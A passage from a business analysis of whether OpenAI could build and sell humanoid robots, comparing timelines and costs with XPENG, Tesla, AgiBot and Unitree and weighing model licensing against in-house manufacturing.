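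The later timetable is harder to believe. If XPENG keeps to its schedule, it will have taken about two and a half years from showing the first IRON to selling the robot. At that pace, OpenAI could show a robot in mid-2027 and start selling it around the end of 2029. Tesla will have taken five years from its prototype to outside deliveries, and at that pace OpenAI's would start in 2032. Tesla is the better comparison because robots need good hands to build data centers or work in factories, but not to work as shop guides.

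AgiBot and Unitree were much faster. Both showed their first humanoids in 2023, and by September 2026 AgiBot had made 20,000. But Unitree's robots still go mainly to commercial shows and research and haven't reached production work on a large scale, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin. OpenAI could probably match their pace if it sold to the same customers, but Altman has promised something more useful.

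Altman's prediction that robots will be walking the streets a few years after the demonstration could still come true by 2030, though most of those robots would probably be Chinese.

### What OpenAI has and what it lacks

OpenAI's best advantage is its models, though rivals have good ones too, and Figure has arranged to use up to 100,000 GPUs to train its own. OpenAI can also be its own first customer. If 50 data-center campuses each took 200 robots, it would need 10,000, slightly more than AgiBot ships in half a year. That would justify a modest production line, far smaller than Tesla's in Fremont.

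OpenAI could match XPENG's spending on robot research without changing its own finances much. Its reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in a single quarter is about 24 times what XPENG is spending on that research in a year. But selling humanoids wouldn't improve OpenAI's finances much either, because worldwide spending on them was only about $740 million in the first half of 2026, less than 7% of that quarterly loss.

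OpenAI's possible share sale in early 2027 makes this more awkward. Unitree, which listed in Shanghai in August 2026, is an example of how investors may react. According to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%* (2026), its shares dropped after it reported third-quarter results. Revenue had risen 70%, but profit had fallen 17% because the company was spending more on AI models, computing and new products. The Chinese business publication Z Finance calculates that Unitree spent 19% of its revenue on research that quarter. Unitree still has a profitable robot business, while OpenAI would be asking new shareholders to pay for robots that have no sales, and the listing might come before the demonstration.

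OpenAI also has no robot factory and no car division to borrow 10,000 people from. A good contract manufacturer could supply the building, the assembly workers and much of the quality control. But OpenAI would still have to freeze the design itself, and Tesla has lost the most time at that step.

Because it is starting late, OpenAI will be learning to make its first hundred robots while AgiBot is learning to repair its first 20,000. Starting late does have one benefit, because parts are getting cheaper and suppliers more experienced. IDC's average price for a humanoid fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, though a shift toward smaller robots may explain part of the fall.

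### Supplying models to other makers

OpenAI could avoid manufacturing by selling the AI models that control robots and letting other companies make the hardware. Google DeepMind already works this way with Apptronik and Boston Dynamics, and Physical Intelligence offers its models to any developer with a robot. Altman has ruled out relying on this alone, but OpenAI could sell models and also make its own robots.

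Supplying models to other robot makers is fairly attractive financially. IDC expects makers to ship more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030. If OpenAI's models ran a tenth of them for $200 a month each, OpenAI would take in $180 million a year for as long as the robots worked. If it instead built those 75,000 robots and sold them for $30,000 each, it would take in $2.25 billion, but at a 10% profit margin it would keep only $225 million, and it would need a factory, spare parts and technicians. Computing costs would reduce the $180 million, perhaps by a lot, unless small models on the robots did most of the computing.

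Finding customers would be the hard part, because Figure, Tesla and 1X all develop their own AI. XPENG plans to charge for software and tokens because He Xiaopeng thinks one-off hardware sales can't support its growth, so it wants the same revenue OpenAI would be seeking. Its planned Model Store for outside developers might give OpenAI an opening, but XPENG would set the terms.

Politics narrows the market further. Chinese companies make 95% of humanoids, and OpenAI cut off access to its models from China in 2024. Chinese makers also have alternatives at home, such as the AI company DeepSeek, which put about 141 million yuan into Unitree's share sale, according to Song. Without Tesla, Figure, 1X, the makers that already work with Google and those in China, OpenAI would have few humanoid companies left to sell to.

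Those customers could also switch to Google's or Anthropic's models if OpenAI raised its price. OpenAI would have more bargaining power with a robot maker if it also supplied the fast controllers and had trained them on that maker's hardware, but this would require the close cooperation that broke down with Figure.

The case for supplying models is stronger outside humanoids. Factories install roughly half a million conventional industrial robots a year, about ten times the current rate of humanoid shipments, and general-purpose models have done best on fixed arms with simple grippers. OpenAI could sell models for those arms now and have a contract manufacturer build a few thousand humanoids for its own sites. This approach would give OpenAI data from its own hardware without a bet as large as Tesla's, but it would also postpone the personal robot for everyone, probably well into the 2030s.
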